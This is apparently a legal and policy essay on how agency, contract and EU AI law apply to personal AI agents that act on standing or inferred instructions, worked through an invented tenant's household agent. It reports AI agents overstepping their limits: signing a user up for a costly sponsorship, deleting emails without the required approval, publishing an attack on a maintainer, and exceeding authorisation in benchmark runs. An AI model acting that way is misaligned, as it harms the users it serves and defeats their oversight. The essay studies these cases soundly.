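# How regulation handles AI agents that act without per-task instructions

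## What it means for an agent to act without being asked each time

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal. While a chatbot returns text and waits for the next message, an agent can also send an email, fill in a form or pay a bill. A personal AI agent does these things for a private individual, and some now available keep working long after the person has stopped using the device. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched one called Muse in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a person shares a goal once and Muse "advances the work on its own".

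Most of the law that applies to such agents predates them. Contract law depends on whether the parties agreed, data protection law on who decided why an organisation would use personal information, payment law on whether the payer authorised the payment, and much of criminal law on what the accused meant to do. These rules assume that a person was fairly closely involved in the act.

Four UK regulators take the view that existing law covers agents even when they act without being asked each time. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom work together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). They set out this view in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper that does not itself set policy. The paper leaves open how a rule that assumes a request applies when nobody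 has made one.

### Four distances from a request

An agent always makes some of the choices itself. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes the normal arrangement as one in which the user delegates the goal and the agent chooses the actions. Those actions vary in how far they are from anything a person asked for.

A per-task instruction ties an agent's action most closely to a person's request because it names the particular thing to be done now. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight for a conference next week. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, choose a flight, enter the payment details and buy the ticket without further instructions.

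Even here an agent can do something the user never asked for. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent bargained with a Swiss businessman and signed him up for a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 francs, or roughly $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and in the end paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

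A standing instruction is one that a person gives once to cover many later acts not yet known. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program first released in November 2025, supports such instructions. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes a grant of "permanent operating authority" that replaces prompting the agent for each task. Its sample order begins "You own the weekly report" and has the agent compile and send the report every Friday, going back to the person only if something looks wrong. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares OpenClaw to a trustee, an established legal role whose duty runs continuously, not only when somebody gives an instruction.

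The Friday report is an easy example because its owner knows what will happen and when. "Sort my bills", one of the DRCF's household examples, is harder. Given once and left in force, that instruction might cover changing a tariff, disputing a charge or cancelling a subscription. The vaguer the wording, the more the agent has to infer about the goal, and no sharp line separates following a broad standing instruction from acting on its own inference.

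An inferred goal is well past that line, because nobody stated it and the agent derives it from a person's data, habits or situation. A promotional image in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* shows a sample message from Muse: "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" No one had set that task, but the message ends in a question, so a person still decides. If the agent placed the order without asking, the same inference would lead to a purchase that nobody requested.

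OpenClaw experimented with something similar, called "inferred commitments". In May 2026 its *Automation* page listed them among the ways the program runs work in the background, and in July OpenClaw described them as "memory-like follow-up check-ins". The August version of the page no longer listed them. Agents have plenty of data for such inferences. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access across several services can work out a user's financial distress, cognitive decline or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks.

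The last kind of agent is one that no identifiable person directs any longer. Whoever started it may have died, lost interest or become impossible to trace, while the software keeps running. None of the four incidents that Yao analyses fully fits this description, but one is close. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personalised attack after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly given it wide freedom to find bugs, propose changes, respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and write blog posts. The operator used minimal prompts and did not read the attack before it was published.

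Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for an agent that changes its own intermediate goals, or starts unvetted actions, without confirming them with the user. Drift can happen while a user is present, so it is not the same as having no one in charge. Yao applies this and other categories to stages of an interaction rather than to whole incidents. That seems right for agents that run for a long time, because an agent can begin with a clear request and months later be working on goals it has inferred.

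### How an agent starts on a task nobody has set

A language model produces nothing until it receives input. When an agent acts without being asked, something other than a person supplies that input, usually ordinary software.

An agent that acts without being asked each time first needs a trigger. Nous Research's *Automation Templates*, written for the company's Hermes Agent, lists a schedule, an event on GitHub, and a call from another online service. OpenClaw originally used a "heartbeat", which it described in spring 2026 as running a turn of the agent at a fixed interval, 30 minutes by default, so that the model could bring up anything that needed attention. The heartbeat has since become an ordinary scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, explicit set-up now creates one job named "Proactive check", which also runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies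 a different interval. The owner can edit, disable or delete the job. If the owner forgets about it, the schedule stays in place, so the agent could keep running when nobody is paying attention to it.

In Hermes Agent, a recurring instruction runs on a timer and "fires as a normal user turn", according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. It enters the conversation as a plain message from the user, who wrote the text only once, perhaps weeks earlier. The conversation then contains a user message from a moment when no user typed anything. Yao wants courts to treat the interaction log as the main evidence of what a person authorised. With a design like this, a court would have to know which "user" messages came from a timer.

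Once running, the agent reads its memory and whatever data it can reach. An OpenClaw job can include a private note, called scratch, which the agent may read and update during a run. Muse retains details that a person mentioned only once. In Meta's example, it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner party invitations.

The model then chooses an action or does nothing. If a scheduled OpenClaw check finds no visible update, it ends without a message to the owner. If the check finds something, the agent plans the steps, and at this point the permissions the person granted at set-up apply.

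A separate system, the Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse can suggest an action, which the Sentinel then allows, blocks or sends to the user for approval. SiliconANGLE adds that the Sentinel tries to match whatever leaves the user's virtual machine to an existing policy that authorises it. A permission can cover a single task or transaction, a whole service, or a period of time. An approval given in September may therefore authorise an action in December that the user doesn't know about.

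Makers of mass-market agents still require the user's approval for some actions. Meta states that Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. According to Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), users can set recurring tasks or triggers for its agent Gemini Spark, which keeps working with the laptop closed. Google says it designed Spark to ask before "high-stakes actions like spending money or sending emails". Neither company wants its agent to ask about everything. Meta executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start to approve by reflex, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

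A limit stated only in the conversation offers less protection than one enforced outside the model. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention a Meta AI security researcher who told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and then wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails from her inbox without waiting. It had the access to do so, and nothing outside the model required her approval first.

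These products are reaching some countries before others. At launch, Muse was open only to adults in the United States (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Associated Press, 2026). Google planned a US beta of Spark for May 2026, and its *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) announced the Australian launch in July.

### The DRCF's five levels of autonomy

The DRCF paper, which dates from March 2026, arranges AI services on a spectrum with five levels.

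| Level | What the system does | What remains with people |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does only what a person asks in the moment, such as summarising a document; has no initiative, memory or outside actions | Everything else |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps, uses approved tools such as search or a calendar, proposes next moves | Carrying the moves out |
| Operator | Handles a bounded workflow from end to end, such as an expense claim; copes with routine exceptions and reports back | Authorising the workflow |
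| Collaborator | Initiates and coordinates work of many steps without constant prompts, within guardrails | Approving high-impact decisions |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Possibly a kill switch or a budget limit |

The regulators placed most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels, and called the collaborator "still mostly theoretical". That judgement quickly became dated. Less than six months later, Meta published a description of Muse that closely fits the DRCF's definition of a collaborator. It describes an agent that moves a goal forward by itself, makes suggestions unprompted and seeks approval for sensitive acts. Meta is now offering this agent to the public, though launch publicity is weak evidence of how well it does any of these things.

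One limitation of the spectrum for legal purposes is that it ranks systems by what they can do and how much supervision they need, rather than by how far an act is from a request. The OpenClaw agent with the Friday report is only an operator on the DRCF's scale, yet no one asks for any particular report. A far more capable system might act only on detailed orders. The level of autonomy helps a regulator judge how much damage a system could do, but the distance between an act and the last thing a person actually said is more useful for deciding whether that person consented to the act or intended it.

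### How long agents run alone, and how often people check

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports figures from real use, mostly of its programming agent Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It measures the length of a "turn", which runs from when the agent starts work until it stops because it has finished, has a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

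The length of a turn, even one of forty-five minutes, is a poor measure of the independence of an agent that looks after a household for months. An agent on OpenClaw's half-hourly schedule starts 48 runs a day, or roughly 8,700 in six months, without a new request before any of them. Each run might last a few seconds.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, and Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible for a programmer with the work open on a screen, but less reassuring for an agent that deals with the gas company at night, when its user is probably asleep.

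Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its public programming interface. Some 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about household use. Still, the groups of actions with the highest autonomy scores included automatic meeting reminders and regular system checks, which are the kind of routine jobs that people hand over and forget.

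*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also suspects that many users were clicking through without reading. It has since replaced the user's approval of each action with an automated check as the default on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A click on "approve" was already weak evidence that the user had chosen the action, and under the new default there is often no click.

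### Maya's household

Suppose that Maya, an invented tenant in the UK who shares her home with a housemate, sets up a personal AI agent. She tells it once to "keep my household running and save money where you can". She gives it her email, her calendar and a payment card with a cap of £500 a month. Months later, with no further word from her, the agent does four things:

- (a) It signs a 12-month energy contract that carries an exit fee.
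- (b) It passes the time of her housemate's medical appointment to a cleaning firm.
- (c) It makes three purchases, of £180, £140 and £150.
- (d) It uses a login that it found in an email to change a record in the letting agent's online portal.

Muse and Gemini Spark, as their makers describe them, would have stopped to ask at least before the purchases, but Maya's agent does not. Her sentence is a standing instruction so broad that the agent had to work out nearly every specific goal itself, and it mentions none of the four acts. Maya chose the agent, the sentence and the access. The law would use the concepts of instruction, user, purpose, consent, intent and responsibility to connect her, or somebody else, to what followed. For each concept, the question is whether the law requires a person to have chosen the particular act or only to have started the agent.

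## How far a general instruction reaches

Maya told her AI agent to "keep my household running and save money where you can". People give human helpers instructions at least as vague, and the law of agency, which covers one person acting for another, has developed rules over centuries for how far such instructions reach. An act within the agent's authority binds the person who gave the instruction, called the principal, as if the principal had done it in person.

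The Restatement (Third) of Agency is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is not a statute, but American judges often cite it. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person shows assent to another acting on her behalf and under her control, and the other person agrees to do so. The Restatement has no force in the UK, where Maya lives, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the common law in the same main categories, so an answer under the Restatement should carry over fairly well.

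### What a human agent may read into an instruction

Actual authority is an agent's power to bind a principal, based on what the principal said or did towards the agent. Under § 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent has this authority if it "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations", that the principal wishes it to do the act. A manifestation is any word or conduct that conveys a wish. The agent must hold this belief when it acts, not when it receives the instruction, which matters a good deal when months separate the two.

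Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) explains that, under Section 2.02, an agent's authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. Authority to do what the principal directed is called express, and authority to do these other acts is called implied. For example, a driver who agrees to take a package across the country has implied authority to buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned petrol.

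Implied authority can cover a fairly expensive choice. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine an assistant who receives an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, though UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had authority because the task was urgent and the boss gave no direction. They also cite *Castillo v Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included dealing with their housing and transport.

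Authority to sign a contract does not always extend to everything in it. Open Casebook gives the example of Adam, whom Paul has hired to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, but he can't bind Paul to a clause in it that requires Paul to arbitrate his claims over bullying at school. In a similar real case, *Yazedjian v ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a tax and estate planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to do so.

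*Dye v Tamko Building Products*, summarised in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), reached the opposite result. Roofers had ordered, opened and installed shingles for homeowners who never saw the terms on the packaging. The court held the homeowners to those terms, including an arbitration clause. The terms came with the goods the roofers were hired to buy, whereas the hospital form had nothing to do with tax or estates. The exit fee in Maya's energy contract is closer to the shingle terms, because it is part of the price of the tariff.

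The Restatement also defines when an agent's reading of an instruction is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the standard is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read them in context, including "circumstances of which the agent has notice" and the agent's duty of loyalty. The agent may also draw the inferences about the principal's objectives that a reasonable person would draw.

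The law therefore already allows for inferred goals. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes an official comment that requires an agent to "infer, in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done". In some circumstances the agent must also ask the principal for clarification. But the inference has to start from something the principal said or did. A housekeeper hired to look after a house may conclude that the boiler needs a service. A neighbour who notices that the householder looks tired has no authority to book her a holiday, even if she would probably want one.

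Agency of necessity is a narrow exception, which *Law at the Speed of AI* describes as independent of the principal's consent. It traditionally covers emergencies in which the agent cannot reach the principal. A burst pipe while Maya is on a long flight might qualify, but a cheaper energy tariff would not.

### The energy contract, if a person had signed it

Suppose that the new tariff costs Maya £110 a month, £15 less than before, with a £75 exit fee. If a human housekeeper had signed the contract on the same instruction, a court would probably find that the housekeeper had actual authority. Energy is part of running a household, and changing supplier is an ordinary way to save money. Fixed terms with exit fees are also common in the UK. The 12 payments total £1,320, but the monthly cost is well below her £500 limit. That limit applies to the card, not to long-term commitments, though a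 court could treat it as evidence of the scale of spending she had in mind.

The answer could change if the housekeeper knew more. Suppose Maya had emailed the letting agent three weeks earlier to say that she would move out in about three months. By the time she left, the new tariff would have saved her £45, but she would owe £75 for leaving it. A reasonable person who had seen that email would not read "save money" as covering this contract. Section 3.09 of the Restatement supports this reading, because authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from changed circumstances that the principal would no longer agree.

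An AI agent may have access to everything Maya has written. If a court treated it as having notice of all her messages, any old one about moving house or disliking long contracts could narrow its authority. A court might reject that approach, since nobody expects a housekeeper to have read ten years of an employer's correspondence. But an AI agent can search Maya's whole inbox before signing anything, and its maker may well advertise that ability.

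Notice also determines what happens to a standing instruction when the principal dies. Under § 3.07, the principal's death ends a human agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. That rule is hard to apply to an AI agent that keeps renewing contracts for a dead person because nobody has told it to stop.

### What the energy company may assume

The energy company can't see the exchanges between Maya and her helper. Apparent authority protects third parties in this position if they reasonably believe that someone has authority to act for the principal. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's. Both beliefs must be traceable to the principal, so a human agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

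If Maya told the company that her housekeeper handled all her bills, but privately forbade the housekeeper to sign contracts longer than six months, the company could still hold Maya to a 12-month contract the housekeeper signed. Under § 3.11, apparent authority can continue after actual authority ends, for as long as the third party reasonably believes the agent still has it.

Agency law fits worse when an AI agent fills in the company's web form with Maya's name and bank details. The company has no belief about an agent's authority, because it thinks it is dealing with Maya. Desai and Riedl explain that a human agent who conceals that they are acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract, and the third party can demand performance from the agent. That is little use to the energy company, since a program has no money and can't be sued. The company would have to argue instead that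 Maya, by handing over her details, led it to think she had agreed.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the reach of a general instruction under US law to depend on what authority the consumer delegated, how they set up the AI agent, and what confirmations the set-up required, but it concludes that these questions are not yet settled. It also suggests that an AI agent might gain implied authority if a user has repeatedly let it do a category of tasks without stepping in. That seems risky if the user has stopped looking, because silence is some evidence of approval from somebody who reads every notification but not from somebody who has muted them.

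Even if the agent had no authority at the start, Maya could later be bound through ratification. Under this rule, as Frankfurt Kurnit describes it, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may count as having authorised it. If Maya learns of the contract and keeps accepting the lower price, she will struggle to dispute the exit fee later, but she cannot ratify a contract she doesn't know about. UK consumers usually have 14 days to cancel a contract they make online, which helps only if they notice the contract in time.

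### Whether software can have a reasonable understanding

All this assumes that the agent is a person. Under an official comment to § 1.04 of the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. The comment describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which puts them in the same legal category as a telephone. Kolt points out that the comment begins this description with "at present", cites only one article in support, and leaves out earlier scholars who disagreed.

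The scholars Kolt surveys are divided on whether agency law should apply to AI agents. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already deals with agents who use their discretion in ways the principal did not expect. Anthony Bellia objects that nobody could recognise the relationship between a "principal" and a bot as agency. Desai and Riedl argue that agency requires both sides to consent, and that software cannot do so. Samir Chopra and Laurence White offer a compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows with the system's autonomy.

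The requirement of reasonable belief is a separate obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it looks. Under a comment that Desai and Riedl quote, the agent must have believed that the principal's permission extended to the act, and that belief must have been reasonable. A court can judge reasonableness for software easily enough by considering how a reasonable person with the same instruction and information would have read the instruction. Actual belief is harder to establish, and Kolt notes that researchers are still trying to find out what an AI system "knows". But courts could drop the requirement of actual belief for software and lose little, because it decides very few cases. It matters when an agent thinks an act is forbidden, does it anyway, and turns out to have been within a reasonable reading of the instruction.

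Classifying an AI agent as a tool can expose its user to more liability than treating it as a legal agent. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman's point that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, so this limit does not apply. If Maya's AI agent had signed a ten-year energy contract, agency law might release her from it, while the tool theory on its own would leave her bound.

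Researchers can measure how well AI agents keep to an instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and developed 286 test tasks from them. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software, for 6,864 runs in all.

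The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Ordinary pressures caused more violations than malicious instructions (23.5% against 17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not explain the difference, since the agents that asked may already have been more careful.

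The 19.2% comes from tasks that each included a known temptation and a forbidden route the researchers deliberately left open, so it does not estimate how often AI agents overstep in daily life. The researchers also took the limits of authority from the original cases and did not apply the Restatement's test. Still, all the models had a safe way to complete each task and a user they could ask. A court would have little basis for presuming that an AI agent's reading of an instruction is reasonable, and would have to look at the particular act.

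### Contracts that machines make

Legislators dealt with automated ordering long before AI agents existed, without making software an agent in the legal sense. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), published by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1999, is a model statute for the American states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a record "without review or action by an individual". The drafters' comments describe it as a tool, such as a car maker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer when the data fall within preset limits.

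The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions* reproduces the three rules of Section 14 as Minnesota enacted them. First, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. Second, an electronic agent and an individual can form one. Third, ordinary contract law determines the terms. If Maya lived in Minnesota, she could not get out of the energy contract merely because she had never seen it.

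Section 14 removes one objection, the lack of human review, but that is not enough to make the contract hers. Section 9 covers attribution, the legal rule that treats a machine's act as a particular person's act. Under that section, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and any kind of evidence can prove this. The drafters' introduction leaves the underlying question to other law, but it also states that machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user", whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction.

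Those two statements are easier to reconcile for the car maker, whose staff chose the limits, than for Maya, who chose neither the supplier nor the length of the contract. In one comment, the drafters accept that electronic agents may one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. A court that favoured the energy company would stress that Maya activated the tool, while one that favoured Maya could use the comment to hold that activation alone no longer determines whose act it was.

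UETA also has a rule on mistakes, but it probably wouldn't help Maya, because she typed nothing herself. Section 10 lets an individual undo an error they made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if that system gave them no chance to correct it.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar gap. Under § 7001(h) of the U.S. Code (2011), nobody can deny effect to a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, provided that their actions are "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. The Act does not define when an action is attributable. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the Act's definition of an electronic agent is broad enough for modern AI agents, and reads the condition as leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. The condition does not settle Maya's dispute, because the contract's validity still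 depends on whether the AI agent's act was legally hers.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance (2026)* criticises the debate about AI agents for relying heavily on common law and neglecting other legal systems, including civil law. The two traditions are close on automated contracts, at least. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case about an airline's booking system, that a declaration made through a computer system comes from the person using it, not from the system. In England, Lord Denning had reasoned in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971) that a car park operator made its offer to drivers through its automatic ticket machine. Maya's energy company would probably make a similar argument, but in both cases a business had set up a machine to deal with customers in a fairly predictable way.

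The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) gives a more direct answer in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a legislature enacts it. Article 7 first applies any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes an automated system's action to the party who uses the system for that purpose, which is Maya in the case of the energy contract.

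Under Article 8, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Maya would probably fail on both conditions. A fixed tariff with an exit fee is a foreseeable result of telling an AI agent to save a household money, and the company received an ordinary application. She would have a stronger case if the AI agent had applied for 40 tariffs at the same address in one night, because the company should have noticed. The article protects users from errors that are visible to the other party, so it does not cover a contract that is unsuitable only because of something in Maya's private email.

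### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

The leading judgment on what anyone "knew" when two programs made a contract comes from Singapore. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, failed to update some passwords, so its trading program stopped receiving price data from other exchanges. Offers on Quoine's platform dwindled, and its system began forcing some customers to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, to close their positions. The only offers left came from the trading software of a firm called B2C2, at about ten bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price in advance as a fallback for when market data ran out.

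Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, as in England, that defence requires that one party knew the other was mistaken about a term of the contract. But no human on either side knew about the trades while the programs were making them.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether the programmer, when writing the software, had known that only a mistaken trader would accept such a price and had meant to profit from it. The majority found no such knowledge, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Lord Mance, the sole dissenter, would have considered what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

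The majority's approach depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. When such a program trades, it carries out a decision the programmer has already made, so it makes sense to examine what the programmer knew when writing it. The judges did not extend this approach to systems that could be said to decide for themselves.

A personal AI agent breaks the link between what a programmer had in mind and the contract the system makes. The developers who trained the model behind Maya's agent never considered her energy tariff. Maya comes closest to being its programmer, but she wrote only one sentence, and the agent might agree to a different contract on another day given the same sentence and inbox. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply to such a system because it doesn't require finding a person who had the trade in mind beforehand.

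However, neither approach would release Maya from the energy contract. Her AI agent made no mistake about the price, length or exit fee. At most, it misjudged whether she would want those terms. Even if that counted as a mistake, she would have to show that the company knew of it. The company's online sales system is probably deterministic, so a court could follow *Quoine* and look at what its programmer knew. The programmer presumably expected customers to want the tariffs it sold.

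### What people must sign to give another person standing discretion

An agent can usually be appointed without paperwork. Spoken instructions are enough for the housekeeper, and under § 3.02 of the Restatement an agent needs written authority only where the law requires a signed record of it. But the law often requires formalities when someone gives an agent broad and lasting control of money.

In a discretionary brokerage account, for example, the broker decides what to buy and sell without consulting the customer. Under Rule 3260 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers, the customer must first give written authority to a named individual, and the firm must accept the account in writing. A supervisor must then promptly approve each discretionary order and frequently review the account for excessive trading. These requirements do not apply if the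 customer specifies the security and the amount and leaves the broker to choose only the price or the timing. That exemption normally lasts until the end of the business day.

The rule's distinction is nearly the same as the one between a per-task instruction and a standing instruction. A customer who says "buy 100 shares of this company today" needs no form, while one who says "look after my savings" needs a form and also gets a supervisor who watches the person managing the money. Maya's instruction is much closer to the second, but her set-up has no equivalent of the supervisor.

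A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the donor, authorises another to act in legal and financial matters. In England and Wales the donor must execute it as a deed. A short statutory form then covers anything that the donor can lawfully do through an attorney, so the authority can be very broad if the formalities are met. For a lasting power of attorney, which can continue after the donor loses mental capacity, an independent person must also certify that the donor understands it, and the Office of the Public Guardian must register it. Section 3.08 of the Restatement similarly allows a written instrument to preserve an agent's authority after the principal has lost capacity.

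The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many American states have adopted, restricts broad wording in another way. Even a general grant of authority does not include the power to make gifts or change the beneficiary of an insurance policy unless the document expressly says so. The rule protects people who may have signed a general form without thinking about its most dangerous uses.

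The lack of these formalities doesn't invalidate the energy contract, because an ordinary household supply contract doesn't require written authority. But they suggest that a legislature writing a statutory mandate for AI agents might require a document naming the agent, express permission for the riskiest acts, and someone to review the results. Maya's one-sentence instruction and card limit fall well short of that. A list of acts needing express permission might have included signing any contract with an exit fee.

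### Agency law as a guide, or software design in its place

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" to identify what can go wrong when anyone delegates, without claiming that courts should apply it to AI agents as it stands. One of his examples is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. No principal could list every contingency in advance, so agency law fills the gaps with a duty of loyalty. Kolt wants developers to build something similar into AI agents, along with uncertainty about what the user really wants, so that the agents ask more often.

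This approach gives fairly specific results for the energy contract. A human agent must disclose facts that the principal would want to know, so the AI agent should have told Maya about the exit fee. A human agent also may not take a benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, so an AI agent should not favour a supplier that pays its developer a commission. But Kolt is pessimistic about enforcement, because financial penalties may not change how software behaves, and people may be unable to monitor systems that act very quickly and on a large scale.

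Desai and Riedl draw the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. They argue that if penalties don't work on software, it is a mistake to apply rules for humans to it when engineers can build the limits in. In their shorter paper, *AI Agents and the Law (2025)*, they criticise Kolt for not showing how developers could put his ideals into practice. They also fear that treating software as a legal agent would lead towards legal personhood, which companies could use to avoid liability. Air Canada tried something like this, arguing that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

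Their alternative relies mainly on application programming interfaces, the fixed formats through which one program sends requests to another. An AI agent can't buy from a shop unless the shop's system accepts the order, and that system can require proof of identity and payment. In their example, a user, Marla, asks for the best phonograph under $500. The AI agent finds one for $399 and asks whether to buy it. She could also have her bank alert her to any transaction over $250, and could contest the charge afterwards.

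These safeguards are better at controlling access and payment than at checking what the user has authorised. The energy company's system can check that the bank details are Maya's and that the form is complete, but an ordinary form doesn't show whether she would accept a 12-month commitment. A monthly bill of £110 would not trigger an alert set anywhere near Marla's level, and reversing a card payment would not cancel the contract. The phonograph example also depends on the AI agent asking first, which Maya's agent did not do. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw can operate a user's computer directly and so get around some of the barriers created by interfaces. They rely on authentication to stop misuse, but Maya's agent already has her credentials.

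Desai and Riedl are closer to Kolt than they first appear. They also use agency law by analogy, and they want developers to train AI agents in the duties of loyalty that computer science has so far left out. Kolt's approach is better for identifying when an agent should ask the user first, and theirs is better for making sure it does. A human agent with Maya's instruction might reasonably switch her to a tariff she could leave at any time, but check with her before locking her in for a year. An engineer could turn that into a rule outside the model that blocks any contract with an exit fee until she approves it.

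## Who the user is and what the system is for

Agency law determines, after an act, whether an instruction covered it. Under product law, a manufacturer must decide before selling a product who will use it and for what, because the tests, warnings and safeguards that the law requires depend on the answers. For example, a toy drill and a builder's drill are different products in law, even if they have the same motor.

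The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies this method to software. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the Act as a combination of bans and advance assessment modelled on EU product safety law. An agent that chooses its own tasks fits the method badly, because part of its purpose only becomes clear after it is sold.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the amended text. The Act would not normally apply to a household in the UK, so suppose Maya has moved to Dublin and given the same agent the same sentence there.

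### Whether an agent is an AI system

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system must infer from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

The definition does not mention a request. Maya's sentence about her household is an explicit objective, and the word "implicit" allows for goals that nobody stated. The input does not have to come from a person either, because the Act's definition of input data includes data that a system acquires directly. An email that the agent opens by itself therefore counts as input, just as a typed message does.

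In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) compare the definition with how agents work and conclude that an agent meets every element. The European Commission, the EU's executive, agrees in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", though agents are not a separate category. On the same page, it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and singles out two of the Act's bans, on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, as particularly relevant to agents.

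### A provider but no deployer

The Act places most of its duties on two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is part of a personal non-professional activity. The Commission's 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user", with the same exception.

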